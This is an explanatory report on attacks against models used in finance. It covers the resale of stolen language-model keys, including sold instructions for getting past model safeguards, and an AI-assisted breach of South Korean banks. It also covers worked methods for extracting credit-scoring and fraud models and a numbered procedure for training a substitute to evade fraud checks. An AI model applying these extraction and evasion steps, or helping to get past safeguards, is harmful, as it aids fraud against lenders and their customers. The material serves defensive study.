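A stolen key to a hosted language model lets the thief use the model for free. It also reveals earlier prompts, but only if the service stores them and lets that key read them. Cohen and Fogel (2026) warn in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that poorly protected model servers can expose conversation histories and customer information. At a bank, those histories could include customers' questions about their accounts.

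### The resale of stolen model access

The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in 2024 for the use of a language model through stolen credentials. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that heavy use could cost a victim over $46,000 a day with one generation of models and over $100,000 a day with the next.

Sysdig also recorded more than 85,000 requests made with stolen access to Amazon's model service, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, much of it sexual, which suggests that most users wanted a free chatbot and had no interest in the victim's business. Some attackers switched on models the victim had never activated, so a bank cannot assume it is safe because it never enabled an expensive model. Some also switched off the logs that record prompts.

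Thieves soon began selling access to others. According to Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*, the group Microsoft sued sold access along with instructions for producing content that the models' safeguards should block. Cohen and Fogel, who work for the security company Pillar, describe a marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. At those prices, a buyer pays $40 to $60 for usage that costs the victim $100. Cohen and Fogel counted 35,000 attack sessions in about five weeks on decoy systems they had set up, so the figure measures attempts and gives little indication of how many firms lost money.

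The most recent figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). According to the summary in David's *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some lost $1 million in total before the access ended. Google believes that one service, which sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, ran on stolen keys.

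The bills are hard to contain because attackers can run them up quickly. CrowdStrike saw one campaign send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, so a spending alert that someone reads the next morning is of little use. None of these reports includes the number of victims that were financial firms. A large bank could absorb a $100,000 bill, but it might also have to cancel the key its customer chat uses, which would stop the chat until staff installed a new one.

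### Faster intrusions

An intruder who gets into one machine usually wants to reach others, and security companies call the time this takes breakout time. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest time of 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one case the intruder began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

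Firms also have less time to repair known flaws. Among flaws with published demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of publication. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, so it does not measure the share of such flaws that attackers exploit. Some of the early activity is fairly harmless. After a Linux flaw was published in April 2026, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike detected in the first day related to people testing the public code, but a group linked to Belarus was using the flaw in just over 20 hours.

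It is uncertain how much of the change is due to AI. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against fast attacks, credits AI with speeding them up, but acknowledges that the time to exploitation was shrinking before the most advanced models appeared. 48 hours is too short for a bank that tests and installs patches once a month, whatever the cause.

### The hack of South Korean financial firms

In late September 2026 an attacker began breaking into South Korean banks and other financial firms. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the attacks to servers where the attacker had left files publicly accessible, including histories of sessions with AI tools.

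The main tool was ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses a language model to look for weaknesses in websites and test them. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that ARTEX ran mostly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in some sessions ran it on Chinese and American models from other companies. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller of API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). The reseller was not necessarily using stolen keys.

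The session histories are better evidence of the attacker's tools than of the attacker's identity. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) adds that the attacker asked Claude where people sell Korean data, which suggests the attacker had no buyer lined up. According to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026), one session contained personal details pointing to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, but CrowdStrike cannot confirm the link.

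The attacker got into one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications, and into another through a system that supports employees' mobile work. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026), Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, said that banks that had tested only their central banking system had left their staff systems and APIs exposed. Asked what AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do, Meyers answered "All of it", which included injection attacks on databases. Injection is an old technique, and proper input checks stop it whether a person or a program is attacking.

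The known damage grew over several weeks. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000. By 5 November, South Korea's Financial Services Commission had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms since 30 September, with more than 470,000 personal records leaked and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The money came from some smaller firms' own funds, not from customers. The commission counts every leak in the period, so one attacker may not be responsible for all of them.

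Reports conflict on what data leaked. The regulator said in November that the data did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. Three weeks earlier, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) had listed names and resident registration numbers among the exposed information. Park also reports that the authorities found security deficiencies at 130, or nearly a quarter, of the 555 firms they had reviewed by 8 October.

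These reports describe stolen data and money, not stolen models. But a service that tells brokers an application's status is probably closely connected to the system that decides it, and an intruder looking for a credit model could start there too.

### Controls on callers and keys

A firm cannot protect an API it does not know about, so the first step is to list every API with its owner, its callers and the data it returns. Firms also scan their networks for unlisted APIs, because the inventory goes out of date whenever a team launches a new API.

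Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use stolen access. The caller proves its identity to a separate service and receives a token, a temporary pass that might expire after 15 minutes. A thief who finds one in last week's logs cannot use it. At the rate CrowdStrike observed, however, a thief with a fresh token could send 1.5 million requests in 15 minutes, so the firm also needs a cap on usage. If the service that issues tokens fails, legitimate callers lose access once their current tokens expire.

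Under mutual authentication, each program proves its identity with a certificate and a private key that never leaves its machine, so a thief who records a request cannot use it to impersonate the caller later. This suits a bank and a credit bureau, but a small broker may struggle to manage certificates and will be cut off if one expires unnoticed.

Per-customer permissions limit what someone can access with a stolen key. A broker's key should give access only to that broker's applications and return only the decision. The same principle applies to cloud permissions ("Theft and loss of access through cloud and model suppliers"), but here the lender has to maintain the rules for outside companies whose needs it may not know well.

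Secret scanning software searches code for strings that look like keys, ideally before a programmer uploads the code. If a key has already become public, the firm has to cancel it and issue another, because older versions of the code and other people's copies still contain the key even after it is deleted from the current version. Replacing keys regularly, called key rotation, also limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft. The main risk of rotation is that a forgotten program still uses the old key and stops working, so firms usually let both keys work for a short time.

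FS-ISAC's *The API Threat Landscape* recommends introducing such controls in three phases. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about threats, says it uses the same approach for its own APIs. A firm first audits its public, private and third-party APIs, then tests possible tools on a small scale, and finally ranks risks and plans repairs. Quick fixes such as rate limits come before slow ones such as redesigning permissions.

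Its example is an unnamed "Bank A", whose audit found APIs that teams had deployed without documenting. The security team tested tools that discover APIs automatically and looked for traffic to unregistered APIs in the logs of the bank's web application firewall, which filters incoming requests. The test also let the team check how often the tools raised false alarms, which matters because blocking on a false alarm turns away a real customer. The bank then planned rate limits, security tokens and quotas on how much data a caller could transfer.

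FS-ISAC calls the results positive but gives no figures for hidden APIs, false alarms or cost. It also doesn't say whether the bank shut down the undocumented APIs or kept them running behind the new limits. Shutting down the ones nobody needed would have been safer, though the bank would first have had to find out who was still using each API.

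## Recovering a model's exact rules from its answers

A caller who has a valid key, sends proper inputs and stays within the usage cap may still be able to work out the numbers inside a model. For a scorecard, this takes school algebra and a handful of queries. Deep neural networks require a good deal of geometry, and the hardest case solved so far took about 106 billion queries.

### Solving for a scorecard

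The example lender's scorecard returns p = σ(w·x + β). The function σ hides nothing, because anyone can run it backwards:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker can compute the left side from the API's answer. The right side is a linear expression in the unknown weights, with the attacker's inputs as coefficients, so each query gives one linear equation. A scorecard with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, and fewer would leave at least one undetermined.

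The example scorecard has two inputs (debt ratio and missed payments), so it takes three queries:

| Inputs | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | β = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + β = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2315 | −1.2 | w₂ + β = −1.2 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.8. The attacker now has the lender's formula and can score anyone with it.

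The attacker can also use believable applicants instead of inputs of zeros and ones. Applicants (0.30, 0), (0.30, 1) and (0.50, 1) would get 0.2497, 0.4256 and 0.5744, which convert to sums of −1.1, −0.3 and 0.3. The extra missed payment added 0.8, so w₂ is 0.8. The extra 0.20 of debt ratio added 0.6, so w₁ is 0.6 / 0.20 = 3. But the queries must vary the two inputs independently. If all three applicants had one missed payment, the attacker could find w₁ but could not separate w₂ from β.

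In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models trained on public data, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies made the same decision as the originals on every case tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries needed depends only on the number of input variables, so a lender that trained its scorecard on ten million loans is no better protected than one that used ten thousand. The attacker can write all the queries in advance and send them in one batch.

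The team ran its online attacks on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services, but only against models in its own accounts. The experiments show that these services returned enough information for an attacker to copy a model, but not that anyone had copied a real customer's model.

### Mapping a decision tree

A decision tree puts each case through a series of tests, so there is no equation to solve. Each case ends at a leaf, and all cases that reach the same leaf get the same answer. Suppose the lender replaced its scorecard with this small tree:

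- debt ratio of 0.35 or less: probability of default 0.04
- debt ratio above 0.35, loan for a car: 0.18
- debt ratio above 0.35, loan for anything else: 0.31

An attacker asks about a car loan with a debt ratio of 0.50 and gets 0.18. That number identifies the leaf, since any other query that returns 0.18 has probably reached the same leaf. The attacker then varies one input at a time. At a debt ratio of 1 the answer is still 0.18, but at 0 it is 0.04, so there must be a split between 0 and 0.50. The midpoint, 0.25, also gives 0.04, so the split must be between 0.25 and 0.50. Nine such halvings locate the split to within 0.001.

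Changing the purpose from a car to a holiday produces 0.31, which indicates a new leaf. The attacker repeats the process from each new leaf until no new answers appear. Tramèr and colleagues call this path-finding.

The researchers tested path-finding on a decision tree with 26 leaves, trained on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records, and hosted by BigML. Path-finding recovered the tree exactly with 1,722 queries. A second version needed only 1,150 and took under 11 minutes. It left some inputs blank, which BigML allowed, and the service answered from the point in the tree where it needed a missing input. This let the researchers map the tree from the top down. A lender's application form would probably reject blanks, so 1,722 is the better guide for finance. The number of queries also rises steeply with the size of the tree, and one with 318 leaves took about 101,000 without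 blanks.

Path-finding can miss a split if the leaves on either side return the same value. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct values, and the basic attack produced a copy that agreed with it on 86% of inputs drawn uniformly at random. Rounding the outputs makes it more common for leaves to share a value ("Limiting and detecting extraction at the API").

A bigger limitation for finance is that firms rarely rely on a single tree. A boosted model, the most common type in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, adds up the outputs of many trees, so its answer doesn't identify one leaf. An attacker could still see the output jump when an input crosses a split, but would have to work out which tree caused the jump and what else that tree tests. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models combining many trees would be harder to extract, but did not test any. Explanations of refusals can make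 trees much easier to recover ("What explanations of credit decisions reveal about the model").

### When the API returns only a decision

A lender can withhold the probability and return only "approved" or "refused". The attacker then has to look for the boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes. For the scorecard with its cut-off of 0.5, the boundary is where w·x + β = 0.

With no missed payments, the lender approves an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.66 and refuses one with 0.67. By halving the search range about ten times, the attacker finds that the cutoff is 0.667. With one missed payment, the cutoff is 0.400. One missed payment therefore counts as much as 0.267 of debt ratio, and the attacker can write down a rule: the lender refuses if the debt ratio plus 0.267 times the number of missed payments is 0.667 or more.

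This rule is the lender's formula divided by 3, and it makes the same decisions. The attacker cannot discover the 3 and so cannot calculate the probabilities, but someone who only wants a loan approved does not need them. The search took about 20 queries instead of three.

Lowd and Meek devised this kind of search in 2005 and applied it to spam filters. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their logistic regression models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. The method does not work on models with more than two possible outcomes, so the team trained copies of those on the models' answers. This took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as when the models returned probabilities. Hiding the probability helps against attackers who can send only a few queries, such as loan applicants, but does little against a customer who can send thousands.

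### Kinks in a neural network

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, much like the scorecard's. In the common ReLU (rectified linear unit) design, the neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

Tramèr and colleagues copied networks with one hidden layer of 20 neurons by training new ones to match the returned probabilities. The copies reached over 99.9% agreement with the originals, using about 5,400 queries on average. But this method can produce parameters that are close to the original ones without matching them. Exact recovery uses the kinks where a ReLU network's flat pieces join, because each kink marks the point where one neuron switches on or off.

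Suppose a single neuron computes the scorecard's sum, 3x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 2. When x₂ is 0, the neuron's output stays at zero until x₁ reaches 0.667, then rises with a slope of 3. An attacker who moves x₁ past this kink therefore sees the slope change by 3, while moving x₂ through the same point changes the slope by 0.8. In a larger network the other neurons also affect the output, but their slopes are the same on both sides of the kink, so they cancel when the attacker subtracts one slope from the other.

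These measurements give the neuron's weights up to a common scaling factor. They do not show on which side of the kink the neuron is active, because the kink is the same either way. The attacker needs a separate step, called sign recovery, to determine the active side. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate the second layer's inputs and repeat the process there.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this approach to copy a network of about 100,000 weights with roughly 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew its layout, could enter any numbers as inputs and received the output at full precision.

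Extra layers have proved to make extraction much harder than extra weights do. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first complete extraction of networks with eight hidden layers, each of eight neurons. One of these networks had fewer than 7,000 weights, yet extracting it took about 300 million queries, 100 times as many as the far larger network of 2020. Another took about 930 million. Both copies were accurate on roughly three quarters of the input range. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer. Liu and colleagues identify numerical imprecision as the main remaining obstacle.

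All of these attacks need numerical outputs. If the API returns only a label, the attacker cannot see the kinks directly, but the boundary between two labels bends wherever it crosses a kink. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) worked out how to recover the weights by following the boundary from bend to bend. They reported extracting 935,370 parameters from a trained network with 832 neurons.

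*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the sign recovery in this test read values from inside the network, which an outsider could not do. The result is therefore less alarming than it sounds. Another difficulty is that some neurons in deep layers are almost always active, so the attacker hardly ever sees them switch. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that waiting for a switch can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, and proposed inferring the missing weights from the next layer instead.

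Their 2026 paper reports the first label-only attack on trained deep networks that needs no inside access to the model. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not the images the networks had learned to classify. Copying each smaller network took about 5.3 billion queries, and each larger one about 106 billion. At a thousand queries a second, that would take about two months for a smaller network and more than three years for a larger one, and a bank might well have retrained its model by then.

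Researchers are removing some of the other assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with attackers who do not know the layout of a convolutional network, a type used for images and so potentially for reading scanned documents. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists attacks on several other network types but describes label-only extraction of one common convolutional design as an open problem. The attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) uses internal values that no API would return in several of its stages, so the paper calls the method "assisted extraction".

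### What stands in the way at a financial firm

Fees alone would not protect a simple model. The table shows what the published query counts would cost at Google's minimum price in 2016, $0.50 per thousand queries.

| Target and what the API returns | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, probability | 41 on average | 2 cents |
| Logistic regression, decision only | 2,050 on average | $1 |
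| German Credit tree, decision and confidence value | 1,150 | 58 cents |
| Network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, full output | 3 million | $1,500 |
| Networks with eight hidden layers of 8 neurons, full output | 300 to 930 million | $150,000 to $470,000 |
| Networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, label only | 5.3 to 106 billion | $2.6 million to $53 million |

Even at $1 per query, a typical logistic regression model would cost $41 to copy. A firm that sells credit scores to other businesses can't charge enough to deter copying without losing its customers.

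**Inputs the attacker does not control** are a more serious obstacle. Our applicant can vary the debt ratio but not the bureau's count of missed payments. Suppose the API returned probabilities to an applicant with one missed payment, who tried debt ratios of 0.30 and 0.50. The sums would be −0.3 and 0.3, which give the weight of 3 and a constant of −1.2. That constant is −2 plus 0.8, but the attacker cannot work out that split from the answers. The attacker would therefore know exactly how the lender treats people with one missed payment, but not what effect a second would have.

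To learn the rest, the attacker needs people with different credit records. Suppose a scorecard has 12 inputs, four from the form and eight from the bureau. With one person, the attacker can recover the four form weights and a combined constant in five queries. Recovering the other eight weights requires at least eight more people, whose records differ in independent ways and whose credit files the attacker can read. The whole attack therefore needs only 13 queries, but nine identities. A ring that trades in stolen identities might have that many. A fraudster who plans to borrow under one particular identity does not need the others, because the partial copy already works for that person.

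Hiding how a service prepares its inputs does not always stop an attacker from recovering the model. By default, Amazon's service sorted numerical inputs into bands before passing them to the model, and did not reveal where the bands began. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by changing an input gradually until the output changed, then solved for the weights as usual. Their most expensive extraction on Amazon took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. The attack relied on the service returning probabilities and letting the attacker vary the raw inputs freely. When a service prepares the inputs and returns only decisions, the Lowd and Meek search no longer works. Training a copy on the answers still worked about as well in the team's tests on linear models. This case is the closest to a real lender, but the team left a thorough study of it for later work.

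**Credit inquiries** limit how many times an attacker can query the model. A full application leaves a record at the credit bureau that other lenders can usually see, and twenty in a week would suggest desperation or fraud. If the scorecard counts recent applications, each query also changes one of the inputs to the next, so the attacker has to allow for another unknown weight. Many lenders and brokers also offer eligibility checks, which generally leave no record that other lenders can see. These are a much better target for a boundary search, although the model behind them may be simpler than the one that makes the final decision.

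An attacker who uses insurance quotes avoids most of these problems. Suppose an insurer starts from a base price and multiplies it by a factor for each of the customer's answers. If two quotes differ only in where the customer parks the car overnight, and the prices are £400 and £500, the factor for parking is 1.25. Taking logarithms turns the price formula into linear equations, so d + 1 quotes are again enough. The method would fail on a boosted pricing model, where the effect of parking could depend on the driver's age or postcode. The attacker would also need to adjust the method if the insurer looked up some facts itself, such as past claims.

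Most of the lender's protection comes from the application form and the credit bureau. A thief with a broker's key can bypass both if the API accepts prepared inputs and returns probabilities. Copying the example scorecard would then take three queries, too few for any usage cap to stop.

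## Training a copy on a model's answers, and using it to evade fraud checks

An attacker can approximately copy a boosted fraud model by training another model on its answers, which researchers call substitute training. The attacker can't recover a boosted model by solving equations, as they could with a scorecard, but substitute training works on almost any type of model. The copy will disagree with the original on some inputs, and those may be the ones a fraudster cares about.

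### Building the copy

Suppose a fraud ring wants to copy a model that approves or declines card payments. The model's inputs include the amount, the time, the type of shop and the age of the account.

1. The ring collects or invents a set of payments to use as queries.
2. It sends them to the target model and records the answers.
3. It trains a substitute model on the payments and their answers.
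4. It looks for payments on which the substitute is unsure, such as those it gives a 50% chance of being blocked.
5. It queries the target with those payments, adds the answers to its data and trains the substitute again. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the query budget runs out.
6. It measures the copy's fidelity on payments it kept out of the training.

Researchers call steps 4 and 5 active learning. A payment close to the model's limit helps to locate that limit, as in the halving search for a scorecard's boundary. A £5 grocery payment that was certain to be approved adds almost nothing to the substitute's training.

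*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of halving into an attack on tabular models, which take rows of facts like those in a spreadsheet. The attacker starts with a few realistic records for each possible outcome. The attack mixes and alters these to make varied new records, discards any that differ too much from the originals, and queries the target with the rest. It then takes pairs of records that received different answers and searches between them, halving the gap eight times for each pair. It uses its remaining queries to test records with one field changed at a time, to values just above or below that field's quartiles, the points that split the data into four equal groups. The attacker can estimate the quartiles from similar data.

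### Which advantages matter most to the attacker

Much of the evidence on substitute training concerns images. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which study attacks on image classifiers. The rest cover text, graphs, recommendation systems and other areas. The image studies are a reasonable guide to which advantages help an attacker, but not to the fidelity figures a payment model would produce.

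In the broadest of these experiments, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025, *Attackers Can Do Better*) tried 180 attack set-ups against each of three models. The models sorted small pictures into ten categories and returned only the category. The table shows fidelity for one of the three models, with all copies sharing the same design.

| Attacker's images | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
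|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the target's training data | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Related real images | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Artificial images | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.3% |
| Artificial images, with active learning | 68.2% | 72.7% | 78.6% | 78.8% | not tested |

An attacker with the right images made a more faithful copy with 1,000 queries than one with artificial images did with 45,000. If the same holds for payments, an employee with access to real transactions has a large advantage over an outsider who has to invent them. Active learning helped most with 10,000 or more queries. With fewer, it lowered fidelity for some of the targets, probably because a copy trained on so little data is unreliable for choosing informative cases.

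The copies in the table also benefited from starting as models already trained on a large general collection of images. A simpler copy without that earlier training reached only 51% with 1,000 of the target's own training images, although its simpler design explains part of the gap. A fraud ring would struggle to find a comparable starting model, since banks rarely publish payment data.

In every study that Oliynyk and colleagues found comparing the two, copies trained on probabilities were better than copies trained on decisions alone. In one experiment they list, by Atli and colleagues, a copy made using 100,000 queries with unrelated images was 88% accurate when the target returned probabilities and 54% when it returned only labels. The lower figure is more relevant to a card fraud model.

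Knowing the target model's design mattered less than earlier work had suggested. With few queries, a smaller network sometimes copied the target better than a network with the same design. A bank probably gains little protection from keeping its model type secret.

An accurate model was easier to copy than an inaccurate one. For the target in the table, a copy of the same design trained with 45,000 of the original images reproduced 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% of its mistakes. Copies of the other two targets reproduced 44% and 51% of the mistakes. This is a problem for a fraudster, who is looking for fraudulent payments that the model wrongly lets through, because a copy can have high fidelity overall and still be a poor guide to the model's mistakes.

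The attacker can also misjudge how good the copy is. Oliynyk and colleagues tested copies on artificial images held back from training, as an attacker with no other data would have to. One copy agreed with the target on 93% of these images but on only 77% of real ones. With related real images, the attacker's test instead underestimated the copy, and one that scored 78% on it actually agreed with the target 90% of the time. A fraud ring that tests its copy only on invented payments could therefore be far too confident when it sends real ones.

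Published attacks are hard to compare because they assume such different advantages for the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues' survey sorted the 47 image papers into 24 combinations of what the attacker knows about the data, the target's design and its outputs. They argue that attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination. No combination had more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none. The papers also measured success differently, and only seven stated whether the target had been trained from scratch. All but two used at least one of the same three simple image collections. Papers that report a fidelity figure should therefore also state the attacker's data, the type of answer the target gave and the query budget.

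### Results for tabular models

*CUTPURSE* contains some of the most recent results for tabular data. Magara and colleagues tested five types of model on six public data sets, with 1,000 queries for five of the sets and 100 for the smallest. Fidelity averaged 80%, compared with 69% for a simpler attack that changed random fields without the boundary search or the quartiles.

The data set closest to consumer credit contains census records, used to predict whether a person earns above a certain amount. On it, copies of a single decision tree reached 71% fidelity, and copies of the other four model types reached 86% to 90%. Those four included random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and are the study's closest model to a boosted one. Across all six data sets, copies of random forests reached 73% to 91% fidelity.

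These figures assume a well-placed attacker who receives probabilities, has similar records and trains a copy of the same type as the target. The method also relies on numerical fields. On the two data sets containing only categories, the varied new records and the boundary search lowered fidelity by 1.7 percentage points on average. Payment data mixes amounts and times with categories such as country and type of shop, so the attack would probably work less well on it than on purely numerical data.

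*CUTPURSE* did not cover boosted trees, and there seems to be little evidence on them. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, lists a study in which Kuppa and Le-Khac copied boosted trees trained on security data. The copying worked better when the target also returned counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have altered a decision. A bank would be unwise to treat the lack of other results as a sign that boosted trees are hard to copy.

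An attacker with no similar records can try to invent them from published statistics. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, drew each numerical field at random around its average, with a realistic spread, and used the results to query small neural networks. On census income data, the copies reached a fidelity of about 88% with 500 queries, but the averages came from part of the same data set. When the team tried to copy a diabetes model using figures from published medical studies, fidelity was about 30 points lower. They found averages for only five of the eight fields, and only for people who had diabetes. A fraud ring would have the same problem, because it could find average incomes in government statistics but not the number of payments a typical customer makes in the hour after changing phones.

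Even a copy with high fidelity can be wrong about many individuals. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied neural networks trained on census data, then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off small parts of it. Some variants of the income model's copy had similar fidelity but disagreed with the copy on 8% to 10% of people, while the figure was close to zero for a model that predicted whether people had moved house. Baltz and colleagues also report that between 20% and 100% of people received conflicting answers somewhere among the variants. This range makes the problem look worse than it is, because a person is counted even if only one of the 5,000 variants per setting disagrees.

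Overall fidelity is a particularly weak measure for fraud models because almost every payment is legitimate. If the target blocks two payments in a thousand, a copy that approves everything has a fidelity of 99.8% and is useless. A better measure for the ring is agreement only on payments like the ones it plans to send.

### Practising on the copy

If a bank's live fraud model refuses several payments in a row, the bank may block the stolen card or investigate the shop that took the payments. With a copy of the model, a fraud ring can test 100,000 versions of a payment overnight without the bank receiving any of them, then send only versions that the copy passes.

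MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, calls this kind of preparation "AI Attack Staging". According to PromptRiskDB's *Create Proxy AI Model*, which reproduces an entry from the catalogue, an attacker can replicate the victim's model through its API, train a stand-in on representative data or use an existing model. A fraud ring that has stolen a bank's transaction records, labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, may therefore not need to query the bank's model.

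A ring without such records needs to get answers from the model before it can train a copy. Making 1,000 card payments to get 1,000 answers would expose the ring in the way the copy is meant to prevent. It would be more practical to use the results of the ring's past payments, logs taken in a break-in, or a stolen key to a fraud-scoring API.

The payments that pass the copy must also pass the original. Researchers call this transfer, or transferability, and measure it as a share:

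transfer rate = altered inputs that fool both models / altered inputs that fool the copy

If the ring finds 200 fraudulent payments that get past the copy and 60 of them also get past the bank's model, the transfer rate is 30%. The copy's value to the ring depends on how far this exceeds the share of its payments that got through before. If that share was 25%, the copy has added little.

Transfer rates can be low. Oliynyk and colleagues measured rates of 0% to 16% in their image experiments. They suspect that their method changed the images too little for the attack to transfer, since it moved each image only just across the copy's boundary, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. Other papers allow much larger changes. The maximum change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across the 12 papers whose settings Oliynyk and colleagues list in their survey, so those papers' transfer rates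 cannot be compared.

A fraudster can allow for the copy's errors by leaving a margin. Suppose the bank's model blocks a certain kind of payment above £400, but the copy blocks it only above £410. A £405 payment would pass the copy but fail at the bank, while a £350 payment would pass both. The margin costs the fraudster £50 per payment compared with the bank's actual limit. The smaller payment doesn't look odd, whereas larger changes to an image might make the tampering visible.

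### Could the altered records be real payments?

Some attacks work directly on the target model, without a copy. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents one for tabular data that is meant to need only the model's decisions. The attack ranks the fields by their influence and alters a record until the decision changes. It then halves the distance between the last version that kept the old decision and the first that got the new one. Finally, it moves the fields back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move only if the new decision holds.

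On a public data set of credit card approvals, the attack succeeded against 95.8% of records with XGBoost and 96.1% with CatBoost, two widely used kinds of boosted trees, and against 97.4% with logistic regression. Earlier attacks on the same data by Agarwal and Ratha succeeded between 32% and 86% of the time, depending on the model.

Kazoom and colleagues limited the attack to ten rounds per record, but a round can take more than one query. The attack also ranks fields using SHAP, which normally runs a model many times on altered versions of a record to estimate how much each field contributes to the model's output. A fraudster who had to make a real application or payment for every query would be caught or run out of identities long before finishing.

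The altered records may also be impossible in practice. Kazoom and colleagues warn that larger steps may make the changes unrealistic. The attack keeps each value within its permitted range and category, but values that are plausible separately can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a bank's fraud model uses both the amount of a payment and its ratio to the customer's average payment. Someone with a stolen card tries to spend £600, and the customer's average is £50, so the ratio is 12. An attack on the table of data might change the 12 to a 3 because that gets the payment approved. The fraudster can't make that change to a real payment, because the bank calculates the ratio itself. To get a ratio of 3, the fraudster must either spend only £150 or find a stolen card whose owner's average payment is £200.

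In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) address this need for consistency between fields. They point out that a loan applicant who overstates their income has to keep the figure consistent with the rest of the application. Their technique trains separate models to predict how dependent fields should change when an attacker alters another field, then adjusts them to match. To catch records that don't fit, they propose comparing each one with genuine records that received the same decision. An altered payment that the model has approved would then have to look normal among approved payments, not just among payments in general. Their tests used data on Twitter users, intensive care patients and video quality, so they don't show how well either method works on payments.

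The success rates above 95% are best understood as the share of table rows whose classification an attacker can change when largely free to edit those rows. A fraudster controls a payment's amount, time and shop, but not the account's age or the owner's spending history. The success rate with real payments would surely be lower, though these experiments cannot show by how much.

### The Proofpoint email filter

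Researchers have copied and then evaded at least one commercial security product, Proofpoint's email filter for companies. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter gave each word in an email a score and marked the email as spam if the overall score was too low.

The researchers built an offline copy of the filter and searched it for the words that most influenced its scores. According to PromptRiskDB, which also reproduces this case from MITRE ATLAS, "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that scored well on the real filter and got past it. They presented the work at a security conference in 2019, and the flaw is listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. The case is good evidence that copying a model to evade it can work against a real product,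 but not that criminals commonly do this.

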